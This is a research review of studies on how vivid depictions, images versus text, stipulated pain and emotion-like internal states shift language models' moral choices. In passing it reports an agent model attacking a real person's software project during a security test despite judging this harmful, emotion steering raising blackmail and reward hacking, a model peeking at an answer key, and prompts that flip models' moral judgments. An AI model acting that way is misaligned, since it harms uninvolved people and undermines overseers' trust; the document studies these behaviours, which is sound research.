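Models' moral choices depend on more than their preferences about victims. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared models with people on 22 realistic dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. When the benefits of an act conflicted with a moral rule, they showed a stronger omission bias, a preference for doing nothing over acting.

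Cheung and colleagues' human comparison is stronger than Raiyan's because they gave the same dilemmas to the models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans, instead of relying on an average from older literature. They also found a bias in the models that people did not share. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* explains that the models' advice could depend on whether "yes" or "no" stood for a given option. By comparing models with and without fine-tuning, they traced this bias to the fine-tuning.

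In the choice model, both biases belong in *a*, the preference for one option regardless of who is in danger. They are not evidence that models overweight vivid victims, but they could easily hide such an effect or be mistaken for one. For example, omission bias would make the model less likely to save the vividly described town if saving that town required action and saving the other did not.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers, and concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements no longer held. Raiyan's donation task has no labelled options, but its results also vary between paraphrases.

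In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026), models rated the moral character of someone who had suffered a minor harm above that of someone who had not, whereas vivid suffering sometimes leads people to think less of a victim. The difference on a nine-point scale ranged from 0.5 for DeepSeek V3.1, about the same as in people, to 1.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A model that rates victims more highly might also be more willing to help them, but the experiment measured only the ratings.

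### An agent whose target is a real person

In response to donation prompts, a model gives a number and nothing happens afterwards. There is less evidence from models that carry out long tasks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported one case from July 2026. During a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack a software project run by a real person who had nothing to do with the test. The institute reported that no harm resulted.

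Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in a simulation to find out what would have stopped the model. In long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. Just before the attack, the researchers edited this summary to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the target was a real human unrelated to the test and that the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about its situation.

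After about four additions of information, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task, but it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Mythos 5 was the most extreme case, but six of the seven models in this part of the investigation often attacked in situations where, when asked separately, they said that doing so would harm real people. The exception was Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model. Järviniemi and colleagues think it may have behaved better partly because it recognised that it was being tested for alignment. Among the models that did attack, the share of transcripts containing any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems ranged from 11% to 57%.

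The added information indicated that the victim existed, but it didn't make the victim more vivid by describing their life or suffering in more detail. Whether a victim exists is highly relevant, so a good agent should respond to it. Mythos 5 failed to do so, which is different from a salience effect, where a model responds to something irrelevant. The replays therefore don't show whether a photograph or a personal story would have made the model stop. An attack rate of 100% could also hide some reluctance, because a model can become less inclined to attack and still do so every time.

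The replays suggest that a donation survey may not predict what a model does during a task. Mythos 5 gave a correct moral judgement when asked but acted against it in the middle of a task. Similarly, a model that divides $5 fairly between Rokia and a famine fund might divide supplies differently after hours of work as an agent, and one that favours Rokia on a survey might ignore her when it has another goal to pursue.

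## Experiments that give models the same choice in words and in pictures

Written appeals can show whether a model favours identified victims, but not whether seeing them would change its choice. The most direct evidence on pictures comes from a March 2026 study in which Yang and colleagues gave six models the same moral dilemmas in words and in pictures. LLaMA-3.2-90B lost its sensitivity to numbers, but not all six models did.

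### One dilemma in three formats

Yang and colleagues wrote a program that generates variations on 23 dilemmas and used it to make more than 84,000 examples. In one dilemma, the model plays a driver whose brakes have failed. The car is heading for six people, and turning it would kill three others instead. The program can change how many people are in danger, who they are, and whether the model's character gains anything by acting. It draws the scene with blocky figures, like those in an old video game, and prints the description of the dilemma inside the picture.

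The text, caption and picture conditions differ in where this description appears. In the picture condition, it appears only as words printed in the image. In the caption condition, the model reads a caption that it wrote itself. The caption includes a copy of the printed words, so the model reads nearly the same typed text as in the text condition, plus about 200 words of detail. In all three conditions, the model must answer with only "yes" or "no", so it cannot write out any reasoning first.

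### Lives saved, intended harm and personal gain

The first experiment varied only the ratio of lives saved to lives lost. LLaMA-3.2-90B acted in about a third of the pictured cases whatever the ratio, and Qwen3-VL-8B and GPT-4o-mini also lost most of their sensitivity to it. With captions, most models responded to the ratio about as they had with text, so the extra detail in a long description does not explain the change.

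LLaVA-v1.6-34B, a model from early 2024, changed the most, acting in about 10% of cases in text and in nearly all of them in pictures. Yang and colleagues call this the most extreme example of a model ignoring consequences, but LLaVA's sensitivity to the numbers was close to zero in all three conditions, so pictures could hardly have reduced it. Instead, *a* changed, which is the preference for one option regardless of the numbers. In the paper's printed examples, acting always means answering "yes", so LLaVA may just tend to say yes to a question inside a picture.

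Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed about as sensitive to numbers in pictures as in text, and Qwen3-VL-32B was more consistent than the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B. All three models date from 2025, so age does not explain the difference between the two Qwen models.

In the second experiment, both sides of the dilemma had the same number of people, and other features varied. One was whether the harm was intended, meaning that the victim's death was the means of saving the others and not a side effect. Intended harm lowered LLaMA-3.2-90B's log odds of acting by 0.42 in text and by 0.24 with captions, but had practically no effect with pictures (an increase of 0.06). For GPT-4o-mini, it made no significant difference in text but raised the log odds by 0.15 with pictures.

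Another feature was self-benefit. In one dilemma, a starving stranger is stealing food, and the model's character will receive a bonus for ignoring the theft. Self-benefit lowered LLaVA's odds of acting by 16% in text (a log-odds change of −0.17) and by 5% with captions (−0.05), but raised them by 58% with pictures (+0.46). The Qwen models moved in the same direction. Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved consistently across the formats, though it favoured its own character's gain more than the other models did.

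LLaVA's shift may amount to very few changed answers. An increase of 0.46 in log odds would raise a model's rate of yes answers from 50% to 61%, but LLaVA answered yes to nearly every picture in the first experiment. If it did so about 95% of the time here too, self-benefit would raise that rate only to about 97%. The benefit goes to a human character the model is playing, so the result does not show that pictures make a model protect itself.

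### Do pictures weaken preferences between people?

In Yang and colleagues' second experiment, models given the choices in text clearly favoured humans over animals (by about 0.9 in log odds), the young over the old and civilians over criminals. They also tended to favour women, the poor and the unhealthy. When the models were given pictures instead, nearly all of these preferences shrank towards zero.

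The third experiment used only the trolley problem and varied the number of people together with their race, sex and profession. Personal attributes accounted for 58% of the influences on Qwen3-VL-8B's choices with captions and 95% with pictures. The share for the number of people fell from about 22% to less than 5%. Yang and colleagues conclude that pictures amplify demographic bias.

The shares don't show this, because they always add up to 100%. Yang and colleagues calculated them by training a separate program to predict the model's answers, then dividing the credit for its predictions among personal attributes, numbers and a general tendency to act. Suppose these three had strengths of 58, 22 and 20 with captions. If pictures halved the strength of personal attributes to 29 and reduced the other two to a combined 1.5, the share for personal attributes would still rise from 58% to 95%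 (29 out of 30.5).

The method may also overstate the attributes' share when a model's answers are partly random. Everyone in the scene has a race, a sex and a profession, so there are many more attributes than numbers. Because the calculation adds up absolute values, small chance contributions from all these attributes accumulate instead of cancelling out.

Both results could be correct even without such an artefact. If a model prefers women among the doctors and men among the labourers, its average preference between the sexes may be zero even though sex affects many of its choices. The second experiment, which changed one attribute at a time, could miss this. Yang and colleagues found that combinations of attributes had stronger effects in pictures. For Qwen3-VL-32B, their measure of how attributes of different people combine rose from about 0.20 with captions to 0.40 with pictures.

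*Edu-MMBias* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer increase in bias in school-related decisions. GPT-4o chose between equally qualified students, shown either in written descriptions or in generated images. For race, its choices differed from a neutral score of 0.5 by 0.009 with text and by 0.187 with images. The image result corresponds to choosing one side about 69% of the time. For family income and status, the difference rose from 0.063 with text to 0.154 with images. The models in the study generally favoured students from poorer backgrounds.

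Li and colleagues scored a refusal to choose as neutral, so some of GPT-4o's apparent fairness in text could come from refusals. An image of a student also conveys more than a written label for race. The study still shows that personal attributes can affect choices more in images than in text, so the weakening of preferences that Yang and colleagues found in game scenes may not generalise.

### What changes between the text and the picture

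These dilemmas don't test whether models give more weight to a harm when it is depicted more vividly. The blocky figures contain little sensory detail, and the scenes show the people on both sides in the same style, so the experiment provides no estimate of g.

Giving a model the same choice in words and in pictures varies how the facts reach the model. The picture condition makes two changes at once: it adds a drawn scene, and it moves the description from typed text into an image. Testing a picture with only the printed description on a blank background would separate them. If a model still ignored the numbers, the drawn people could not be the reason.

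Yang and colleagues propose two explanations. One is that pictures prompt fast, intuitive responses, as they are said to do in people. The other is that safety training done mainly in text carries over poorly to images. As evidence for the second, they point out that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused fewer questions when it saw pictures. But it refused only 1.06% of the text dilemmas and 0.51% of the picture dilemmas in the second experiment, and 0.55% and 0.06% in the trolley experiment. Because refusals were so rare, the drop is weak evidence about the other 99% of answers.

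The idea that pictures bypass safety training also fits LLaVA poorly. Yang and colleagues included LLaVA as a model with little such training, yet its willingness to act changed the most.

### Weaker reasoning from images

Models may reason less accurately about information in a picture, whether or not the question is moral. Van Sprang, Samson and colleagues tested this in *Same Content, Different Answers* (December 2025), using questions on school subjects, science and mathematics. They gave 15 models each question as typed text, as an image of the same text, and as a mixture of the two. They also had each model copy out the words in the image, and counted only the questions it copied perfectly.

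The share of questions on which a model gave the same answer in all three formats ranged from 6.6% to 90.7% across models. For GPT-4o-mini, which Yang and colleagues also tested, it was 71.3%. On a broad test of academic knowledge, GPT-4o-mini answered 84.4% of questions correctly when they were shown as text and 77.0% when they were shown as images. Van Sprang and colleagues also wrote new systems of equations, so that no model could have seen the answers during training. GPT-4o-mini copied all of these correctly but still solved slightly fewer from images (62.0%) than from text (65.3%).

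Several of Yang and colleagues' results look like this kind of weakness. Pictures reduced the models' responses to many unrelated factors, including numbers, species, age and intended harm. The scenes convey wealth, health and education only through printed words, so if preferences on those attributes also shrank, a striking picture of a rich or sick person cannot be the cause. The larger Qwen model had an advantage on the academic questions too, where Qwen2.5-VL-32B was consistent on 84.7% and the 7B version on 64.6%.

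Misreading alone probably does not explain the problem. In the experiment on numbers, the models copied the printed descriptions with 95% to 99.9% accuracy. The evidence from the trolley experiment is weaker, because accuracy fell to 84% for LLaMA-3.2-90B and 67% for GPT-4o-mini, partly because models sometimes refused to copy the text. A model can also copy "six humans" correctly but fail to use the number when it makes its choice.

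It is harder to explain why a loss of a few percentage points on academic questions would become an almost total loss of sensitivity to numbers in the dilemmas. Differences between the two tests could matter. Van Sprang and colleagues used clean text on a white background and let the models reason step by step, while Yang and colleagues added a busy scene and allowed only one-word answers. Yang and colleagues also ran the LLaVA and Qwen models in a compressed form, which may have reduced their accuracy somewhat.

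Lower accuracy should also move a model's responses towards zero but not past it, so the change in sign on self-benefit must have another cause, at least for LLaVA. GPT-4o-mini's move to +0.15 on intended harm also suggests another cause, though the effect is small.

A factual question about the same pictures, such as which track has more people on it, would help test whether weak perception explains a model's choices. If the model could answer correctly in one word but still ignored the difference when choosing whom to save, weak perception would not be enough to explain its choices. Yang and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash factual questions about the trolley scenes, but they report only how often it refused to answer, not how often it was right.

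Lower accuracy is the simplest explanation for most of the loss in number sensitivity. If it is right, the loss should shrink as models get better at using images. GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, both from 2025, were already consistent on about 90% of the academic questions, and the strongest models of December 2026 are much newer.

### Value judgments that change when a scene replaces the words

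In the experiments on dilemmas and academic questions, the picture contains the words. *ValueGround* (Wang, Leiter and colleagues, April 2026) instead compares written answers with wordless scenes. It uses 224 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's attitudes, and asks six models which of two answers better matches the prevailing view in each of 13 countries. In one version, the answers are in words, such as "agree" and "disagree". In the other, each answer is a cartoon scene, and the two scenes differ mainly in the detail that expresses the answer.

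The models chose correctly 72.8% of the time with written answers and 62.6% with scenes. Guessing would be right half the time, so the scenes removed almost half of the models' advantage over chance. Replacing the words with scenes reversed between 22% (GPT-5.4 mini) and 39% (Claude Haiku 4.5) of a model's answers. All six models switched from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right.

One question was whether a wife earning more than her husband is almost certain to cause problems. When the answers were written, Gemma 3 27B predicted that Brazilians would disagree, and explained that attitudes had changed in recent decades. When the answers were cartoons of a tense couple and a contented couple, it chose the tense couple and explained that traditional gender roles were still influential in Brazil. The model could apparently argue for either answer, and the format affected which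 one it chose.

To check whether the models had simply misunderstood the cartoons, Wang and colleagues showed them both scenes and both written answers and asked which scene went with which answer. The models matched 86.5% of the pairs correctly. Even on the questions where a model had matched the scenes correctly, it averaged lower with scenes (64.9%) than with words (72.6%). Wang and colleagues conclude that recognising the scenes is not the only difficulty.

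That conclusion is reasonable but less certain than it seems. In the matching test, the model could see from the written answers what to look for, and a guess had a 50% chance of being right. In the main test, the model had to work out what each scene meant without that help. For GPT-5.4 mini, one of the newer models, the gap on correctly matched questions was only 1.9 points, so failure to recognize what the pictures show may explain most of its difficulty with them.

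These are also predictions about a country's values, not the model's own choices, and nobody in the scenes needs rescuing. Wang and colleagues kept exaggerated emotion out of the pictures because it might give away the answer. The results therefore show that a judgment can change with the format even when the pictures are fairly bland.

### Irrelevant images in a prisoner's dilemma

The scenes in *ValueGround* are integral images because they contain the answers. *The Effects of Visual Priming on Cooperative Behavior in Vision-Language Models* (Ong, April 2026) tested incidental images on six models playing a prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperate, each loses $1, and if both defect, each loses $3. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other player loses $5. Each player therefore loses less by defecting, whatever the other does, but both lose less if they both cooperate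 than if they both defect.

Ong put the rules in typed text and added a generated image of someone being either kind and helpful or aggressive and selfish. There were about 30 images of each type, and each model made 200 choices for each image. The instructions described a repeated game, but every prompt said there had been no prior rounds, so the models always made a first move and never reacted to another player's behaviour.

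The table shows how often the models defected. Ong also told the three open-weight models to think step by step before choosing.

| Model | Kind image | Aggressive image | Kind image, step by step | Aggressive image, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.3% | 1.6% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1.6% | 7.0% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 91.7% | 96.7% | Not tested | Not tested |
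| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29.8% | 38.4% | 57.3% | 59.6% |
| Pixtral-12B | 63.2% | 73.3% | 80.5% | 81.1% |
| LLaMA-3.2-11B | 79.4% | 79.5% | 71.2% | 67.9% |

Five of the six models defected significantly more often after an aggressive image. Ong reports effect sizes (d) of up to 1.97, but these are about 1.4 times as large as the published means and standard deviations imply. The usual formula gives a d of 1.37 for Qwen. Even that value makes the effect seem larger than it is, because each score combines 200 choices and so varies little. The defection rates differ by about 1 to 10 percentage points.

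Step-by-step reasoning nearly removed the difference for Qwen and Pixtral, but it also made both models defect more often with either type of image. The instruction to use "Theory of Mind" and plan ahead may have drawn their attention to the advantage of defecting. LLaMA-3.2-11B had shown no difference to begin with.

Telling the models to ignore the image worked less well, clearly reducing the difference only for GPT-4o. For some models, the presence of any image also mattered. Pixtral defected in 37% of choices without an image and 63% with a kind one, a larger change than between kind and aggressive images. *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (2024) reports an experiment on other high-stakes decisions in which even a placeholder image shifted models' decisions.

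Ong's second experiment showed the payoffs in a picture of a table and varied only the colours, shading mutual cooperation green and mutual defection red, or the reverse. Gemini 2.0 Flash defected in 38.0% of choices when cooperation was green and in 96.4% when defection was green. GPT-4o's defection rate rose from 1.3% to 8.2% and Pixtral's from 3.0% to 12.3%, while the rates for Claude 3.5 Haiku and LLaMA-3.2-11B did not change significantly.

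Gemini's result is the largest effect of an irrelevant visual feature in this section, at about 3.8 in log odds. However, green often means "correct" or "go", so the model may have read the shading as advice. The experiment also used only one pair of tables, and other designs might give different results.

Neither experiment includes a picture of a victim. The first depicts behaviour that might harm someone, and a model could take an unexplained picture of an aggressive person as a clue about its opponent. The experiments do show that an image can change a decision even when the model has all the relevant facts in typed text. Yang and colleagues' design cannot test this.

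### Typed arguments and drawn arguments

Even if pictures can overwhelm a model's sense of numbers, they were relatively ineffective at changing moral judgments in *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?*, a January 2026 study of 23 models. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave each model images and descriptions of moral situations and recorded whether it judged the behaviour acceptable. They then tried to reverse the judgment in five ways.

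Repeatedly telling a model that it was wrong, for up to five turns, reversed about 59% of its judgments. Forcing its reply to begin with the opposite answer reversed about 63%. A misleading argument in the typed prompt, such as a made-up legal or historical excuse, reversed about 43%. Printing such an argument in the image reversed about 25%, and adding an icon such as a green tick or a red cross reversed about 13%.

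Liu and colleagues conclude that models are more vulnerable to text than to images. Some of these comparisons are uneven, since five rounds of disagreement put more pressure on a model than one small icon. In the fairest comparison, typed arguments still swayed models much more than printed ones.

Some models' poor ability to read images explains part of the gap. Arguments printed in the image reversed only about 4% of judgments by LLaVA-1.5-7B, while typed arguments reversed 41%. Liu and colleagues think this old model could barely use the altered images. For Qwen3-VL-30B, a 2025 model that is much better with images, printed arguments reversed about 35% of judgments and typed ones 50%. Models may therefore become easier to mislead with images as they get better at reading them.

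These results fit with Yang and colleagues' because in both studies, words inside an image influenced the models less than typed words did. In Yang and colleagues' dilemmas, those words included the number of lives at stake, so the numbers had less effect on the models' choices, which looks like a moral failure. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the words were a bad argument, so the models were less likely to be swayed by it, which looks like resistance to manipulation.

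The depicted scene can still have its own effect. Pictures of kind and aggressive people shifted the responses of five models Ong tested by up to ten percentage points, and cartoon scenes reversed many of the predictions in *ValueGround*. The evidence doesn't show that pictures dominate these models' decisions or that the models mostly ignore them.

For the two earthquake towns, it matters a great deal whether the agent gets the number of victims from text or from an image. If each report is a poster or a screenshot, the numbers may have much less influence on the agent's choice, and even a slight preference for the photographed town could then determine it. Yang and colleagues' results do not imply that the numbers will lose influence when the agent reads both in typed reports and sees a photograph beside one of them.

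Under the choice model, this second effect could be large. If the photograph adds 0.36 to the log odds, the illustrative figure taken earlier from salience theory, one photographed victim would count for about 1.9 plainly described victims at LLaMA-3.2-90B's number sensitivity in text, about 0.57. At its sensitivity in pictures, at most 0.05, one photographed victim would count for more than 1,000. The photograph would add the same amount to the log odds in both cases, but in the second the number of victims would have almost no effect on the choice.

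### No test of more and less graphic images

No published experiment on AI models appears to vary how graphic an image of harm is while keeping the facts and the choice the same. Such an experiment could use a muted and a bloody photograph of the same injury, with typed text that fully describes the injury in both cases. Salerno's comparison of colour and black-and-white photographs came close to this design with human jurors.

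The nearest substitute, *Kiss up, Kick down* (2024), varies aggression instead of harm. Models played an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. The researchers gave each model an image to represent it and, in one study, also showed it the opponent's image. They selected five images for each level of aggressiveness. Having more than two levels makes it possible to test whether behaviour changes steadily with the picture. However, the images represented the players, and the experiment did not depict harm to anyone.

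Graphic photographs also raise a practical problem, because some models refuse to respond to them. *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026) tested models on sets of pictures that people had already rated for emotional effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 88 images and GPT-4.1 refused 34. If a model refuses the most disturbing photographs in a test of vividness, only the milder ones remain, and the test may miss an effect that depends on gore. When models did answer, they tended to overestimate viewers' emotional responses and had particular trouble judging arousal, so researchers would need people rather than models to rate how vivid the photographs are.

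## Harm to the model itself: stated pain, preferred inputs and internal states

The cases so far put only people at risk, but an AI agent may also face options that would damage the agent itself, as when a rescue robot must decide whether to enter a building that could collapse on it. Presenting that damage vividly might make the agent give up more to avoid it, including help for someone else. Most language models have no body to damage, so researchers have mainly told them that an option will hurt, or altered their internal activations directly.

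### Points against pain

Biologists can measure how strongly an animal dislikes something by offering it a reward for tolerating that thing, such as better food in a colder place. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024) adapts this method into a written game. The model picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points, with instructions to maximise its score. In one version, the prompt says that choosing 3 will cause "a momentary feeling of pain", so the model has to give up one point to avoid the pain. In another, 3 is harmless and the prompt says that choosing 2 will bring a feeling of pleasure.

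The prompt gave the intensity either as a number from 1 to 10 or as one of eight verbal labels, from "extremely mild" to "excruciating" for pain or "exhilarating" for pleasure. Nine models, the newest from 2024, answered each version 50 times. When the prompt mentioned neither pain nor pleasure, all nine took the three points every time.

When pain was given as a number, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ clearly traded it off against points, accepting low levels of pain for the extra point and switching from 3 to 2 once the pain passed a threshold. The steepness of the switch is measured as a slope in log odds, the same measure as number sensitivity but applied to severity. The slope was −2.79 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so each extra step of pain cut the odds of choosing 3 by about 94%. It was −0.86 for Llama 3.1 405B, a cut of 58%. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided the pain at every level,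 which shows that they put avoiding pain ahead of gaining a point. It doesn't show how much worse they rated pain of 9 than pain of 2.

Some models behaved differently when words replaced the numbers. Llama 3.1 405B responded to numbered pain levels but took the three points whatever the verbal label. GPT-4o mini avoided pain at every verbal level, but consistently avoided numbered pain only from level 3 upwards. Command R+ avoided "extremely intense" pain but took the three points again for "excruciating" pain, the most vivid label on the scale. Keeling and colleagues suspect that some models did not rank the labels as intended. They also decline to compare the two scales numerically, because one has ten levels and the other eight.

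The game may not measure concern for the model itself. Claude 3 Opus sometimes refused to play, once saying that it would not encourage "acts involving self-harm or pain, even hypothetically". Keeling and colleagues attribute such behaviour to safety training. A model trained to steer users away from hurting themselves might avoid option 3 for the same reason, and would then be treating its own stated pain much as it treats anyone else's.

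### When a number works and a word does not

In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (February 2026), Bianco and Shiller tried the game on Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model that Google released in 2024. The differences between numbers and words were much larger.

| Condition | Usable answers | Chose 2 | Chose 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pain or pleasure | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Choosing 3 hurts, intensity as a number | 498 | 494 | 0 |
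| Choosing 3 hurts, intensity in words | 399 | 393 | 2 |
| Choosing 2 is pleasant, intensity as a number | 497 | 486 | 4 |
| Choosing 2 is pleasant, intensity in words | 400 | 1 | 397 |

Gemma took the painful option in only 2 of 897 usable answers. Any mention of pain, even "extremely mild" pain or pain of 1 out of 10, was enough to make it give up a point.

Pleasure had an equally uniform effect within each format, but the choices reversed between formats. Gemma gave up a point for pleasure in 98% of cases when the intensity was a number and in 0.25% when it was a phrase. The log odds of that choice differ by about 10.8 between the formats, far more than the 3.8 by which green and red shading moved Gemini 2.0 Flash in the prisoner's dilemma. The 10.8 figure is unreliable because it depends on a handful of exceptions, but the reversal is clear.

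"Pleasure ranked 1" drew Gemma toward the pleasurable option more than "exhilarating pleasure" did, the opposite of what would be expected if vivid wording gave an outcome more weight. One possible reason is that Keeling and colleagues' numerical prompt defines the top of its scale as "the most pleasurable experience imaginable", and the verbal prompt contains no such phrase. Another is that Gemma may have treated the rating as extra points. In that case, two points plus a pleasure rating of 2 or more would beat three points, and a rating of 1 would tie. Rating the pleasure with letters instead of numbers would test this idea. Under either explanation, the format changed the choice without making the outcome more vivid in the ordinary sense.

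Bianco and Shiller also looked in Gemma's activations for the source of its choices. They found a direction that perfectly separated the pain prompts from the pleasure prompts, starting in the first layers. This is unsurprising, because one set contains the word "pain" and the other the word "pleasure".

Steering was a harder test. At the most effective location found, adding a large amount of this direction raised the log odds of choosing 2 over 3 from 1.25 to 3.25, and subtracting the same amount lowered them to −0.94. Those log odds correspond to the chance of choosing 2 over 3 rising from 78% to 96% or falling to 28%. But small amounts had almost no effect, and at one layer the same change moved the choice the opposite way. The study covered only the first 16 of the model's 42 layers and did not test why numbers and words had such different effects. The paper's proposed next step is to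 check whether a direction learned from the numerical prompts also works on the verbal ones.

### Asking models which experiences they prefer

A number or a single adjective gives little detail about a harm. Richard Ren and colleagues studied much richer inputs in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), which covers 56 models. They wanted to measure "functional wellbeing", meaning behaviour that, in a being with clear moral status, would indicate that things were going well or badly for it. They take no position on whether the models feel anything.

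The philosopher Iwan Williams describes their method in a review of this research (Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*). The researchers put two transcripts into a model's context, formatted as if the model had taken part in both conversations. They then asked, "Which one of these experiences made you more happy / less sad?" From many such comparisons they fitted a score for each experience, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ that reflects how variable the model's valuation is. In a standard model of this type, the probability that the model prefers A is

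P(A) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 0.7, the better experience wins about 84% of the time. The formula is a close relative of the log-odds model, and a large σ has the same effect as noisy choices.

Two other measures partly agreed with these scores. Models rated single experiences from 1 (very unhappy) to 7 (very happy), and these ratings had an average correlation of 0.47 with the comparisons across 42 models. When models could call a function to end the conversation, they tended to use it more in conversations with low scores, though Williams notes that this relationship was much stronger in some models than in others.

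Users' attempts to get round a model's safety rules scored −1.63, the lowest of any common type of conversation, and conversations with a user in crisis scored −1.34. The scores rank conversations by their self-reported effect on the model, not by which harm it would prevent. They therefore don't show that the models would put avoiding manipulation ahead of helping a person in danger, just as a doctor may find a dishonest patient more unpleasant than a dying one and still treat the dying patient first.

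### Optimised texts and images

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* tested inputs designed to be as attractive or unattractive to a model as possible. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for better results, was used to write texts that a model would prefer in a hypothetical comparison. One text for Qwen 2.5 72B, a 2024 model, describes sunlight through leaves, the smell of fresh bread and "soft grass beneath bare feet". In settings that the Center calls contrived, models chose such a text over saving a human life. A newsletter on *AI Wellbeing* adds that models preferred descriptions of mundane pleasures, such as a cosy afternoon, to curing cancer, and that some models judged the most unpleasant inputs to be worse than a large-scale nuclear war.

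The researchers selected these texts for being preferred, not for being vivid, so the choices don't establish an extreme vividness effect, even though a sensory scene outweighs a plainly stated death. Suppose vivid language had no effect on average, and models' preferences for vivid texts varied randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The best of 1,000 such texts would still score about 3.2. An optimiser that keeps improving its best attempts can reach much higher scores. Its winning text shows how far a model's preferences can be pushed, but almost nothing about how models respond to a typical vivid description.

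The content changes along with the style. The pleasant text adds friends, safety and love, which are reasons to prefer the scene. An unpleasant text written for Llama 3.3 70B describes endless, helpless suffering and calls it "infinitely worse than nonexistence". A reader who believed that would have good reason to give it enormous weight, even if it were plainly worded. It is also not clear who benefits from the pleasant scene. Bare feet and a cup of tea suggest a human being, so a model that chooses the scene over a life may not be choosing its own comfort.

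The researchers made the images by adjusting the individual pixels of small pictures, and the results look like noise to people. Models nevertheless described the preferred images as kittens, baby pandas or a smiling woman with a baby, and one of the dispreferred images as a disfigured face with blood. Ren says in the Fortune article *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks* (Gioino, 2026) that the process optimised only for "what do you prefer, A or B". The images' effect on models doesn't come from detail that a person would recognise as vivid.

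These experiments show that an image can influence a model without giving it any relevant facts. According to Gioino, models shown the unpleasant images wrote uniformly bleak text, and one described the future with the single word "grim". When promised more of the pleasant inputs, models that had been exposed to them became more willing to comply with requests they would normally refuse. The images were optimised over thousands of rounds, so the experiments don't show how strongly an ordinary photograph of an injured person or a broken machine would influence a model.

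### Emotion concepts that change behaviour

Other researchers have looked inside models for representations of emotion, through which a vivid depiction might have its effect. Williams reports a 2026 study by Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025). They had the model read short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over its stories and subtracted the average for the other emotions. The resulting directions varied mainly along a single dimension, which correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant or unpleasant the emotions are.

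These representations respond to plain numbers as well as to stories. Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model versions of a message from someone who had taken Tylenol for back pain, changing only the dose. As the dose rose from safe to dangerous, the activations shifted along the pleasant–unpleasant dimension. So a harm can affect this part of the model's processing without being described movingly. Comparing vivid and plain accounts of the same overdose would show whether vividness has any additional effect.

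Steering experiments showed that the emotion directions also affect behaviour. In one test, the model could blackmail a person who was blocking its goal. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) cites Sofroniew and colleagues' finding that steering towards desperation raised the rate of blackmail from 22% to 72%. It also raised reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, from 5% to 70%. Jhaveri and colleagues point out that the steering changed neither the model's goal nor its understanding of the situation. Williams reports that steering towards happiness and towards sadness both reduced blackmail, so unpleasantness alone does not explain it.

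Researchers usually produce these effects by editing activations directly, which photographs and stories don't do. Jhaveri and colleagues find that ordinary inputs produce weaker and less consistent states. When they repeatedly rejected answers from Gemma 3 27B, a 2025 model, it expressed more frustration and broke rules more often, and the rate at which it looked at the answer key rose by 38 percentage points. Ordinary text can therefore change a model's behaviour in a similar way, though repeated rejection also gives a model a practical reason to look for help.

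### A direction for pain

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, looked for a direction in models' activations that was specific to pain rather than to negative feeling in general. They wrote 100 sentences about physical, psychological, social, moral and cognitive pain, and 100 comparison sentences about things such as fear, anger, decay and harmless bodily sensations. They subtracted the average activations for the comparison sentences from those for the pain sentences to get a candidate direction. They then removed the patterns that varied most among the comparison sentences, so that the direction would not just reflect differences in ordinary text. The method produced a usable direction in all 25 open-weight models they tested.

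Next they measured how strongly the direction was active in 420 short conversations. In some, the user insulted, manipulated or threatened the model. In others, the user was grieving, injured or in crisis. The scores below are standard deviations from each model's average over all the conversations.

| Direction | Harm aimed at the model | User suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | +0.43 | −0.60 |
| Fear | +0.16 | +0.38 |
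| Negative emotion | +0.23 | +0.29 |

In all 25 models, harm aimed at the model scored higher on pain than user suffering did. User suffering, such as a migraine, a broken arm or a kidney stone, had the lowest pain score of all, −1.43, below casual chat. Threats to shut the model down scored +0.23 on pain but +0.70 on fear. Tagliabue and colleagues interpret this gap as the difference between a present harm and a possible future one.

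This pain direction is therefore an unlikely cause if a vivid account of someone's injuries changes a model's choice. The fear and negative-emotion directions are better candidates, since they do respond to suffering users. But all of these conversations were in text, and the researchers did not compare vivid accounts with plain ones.

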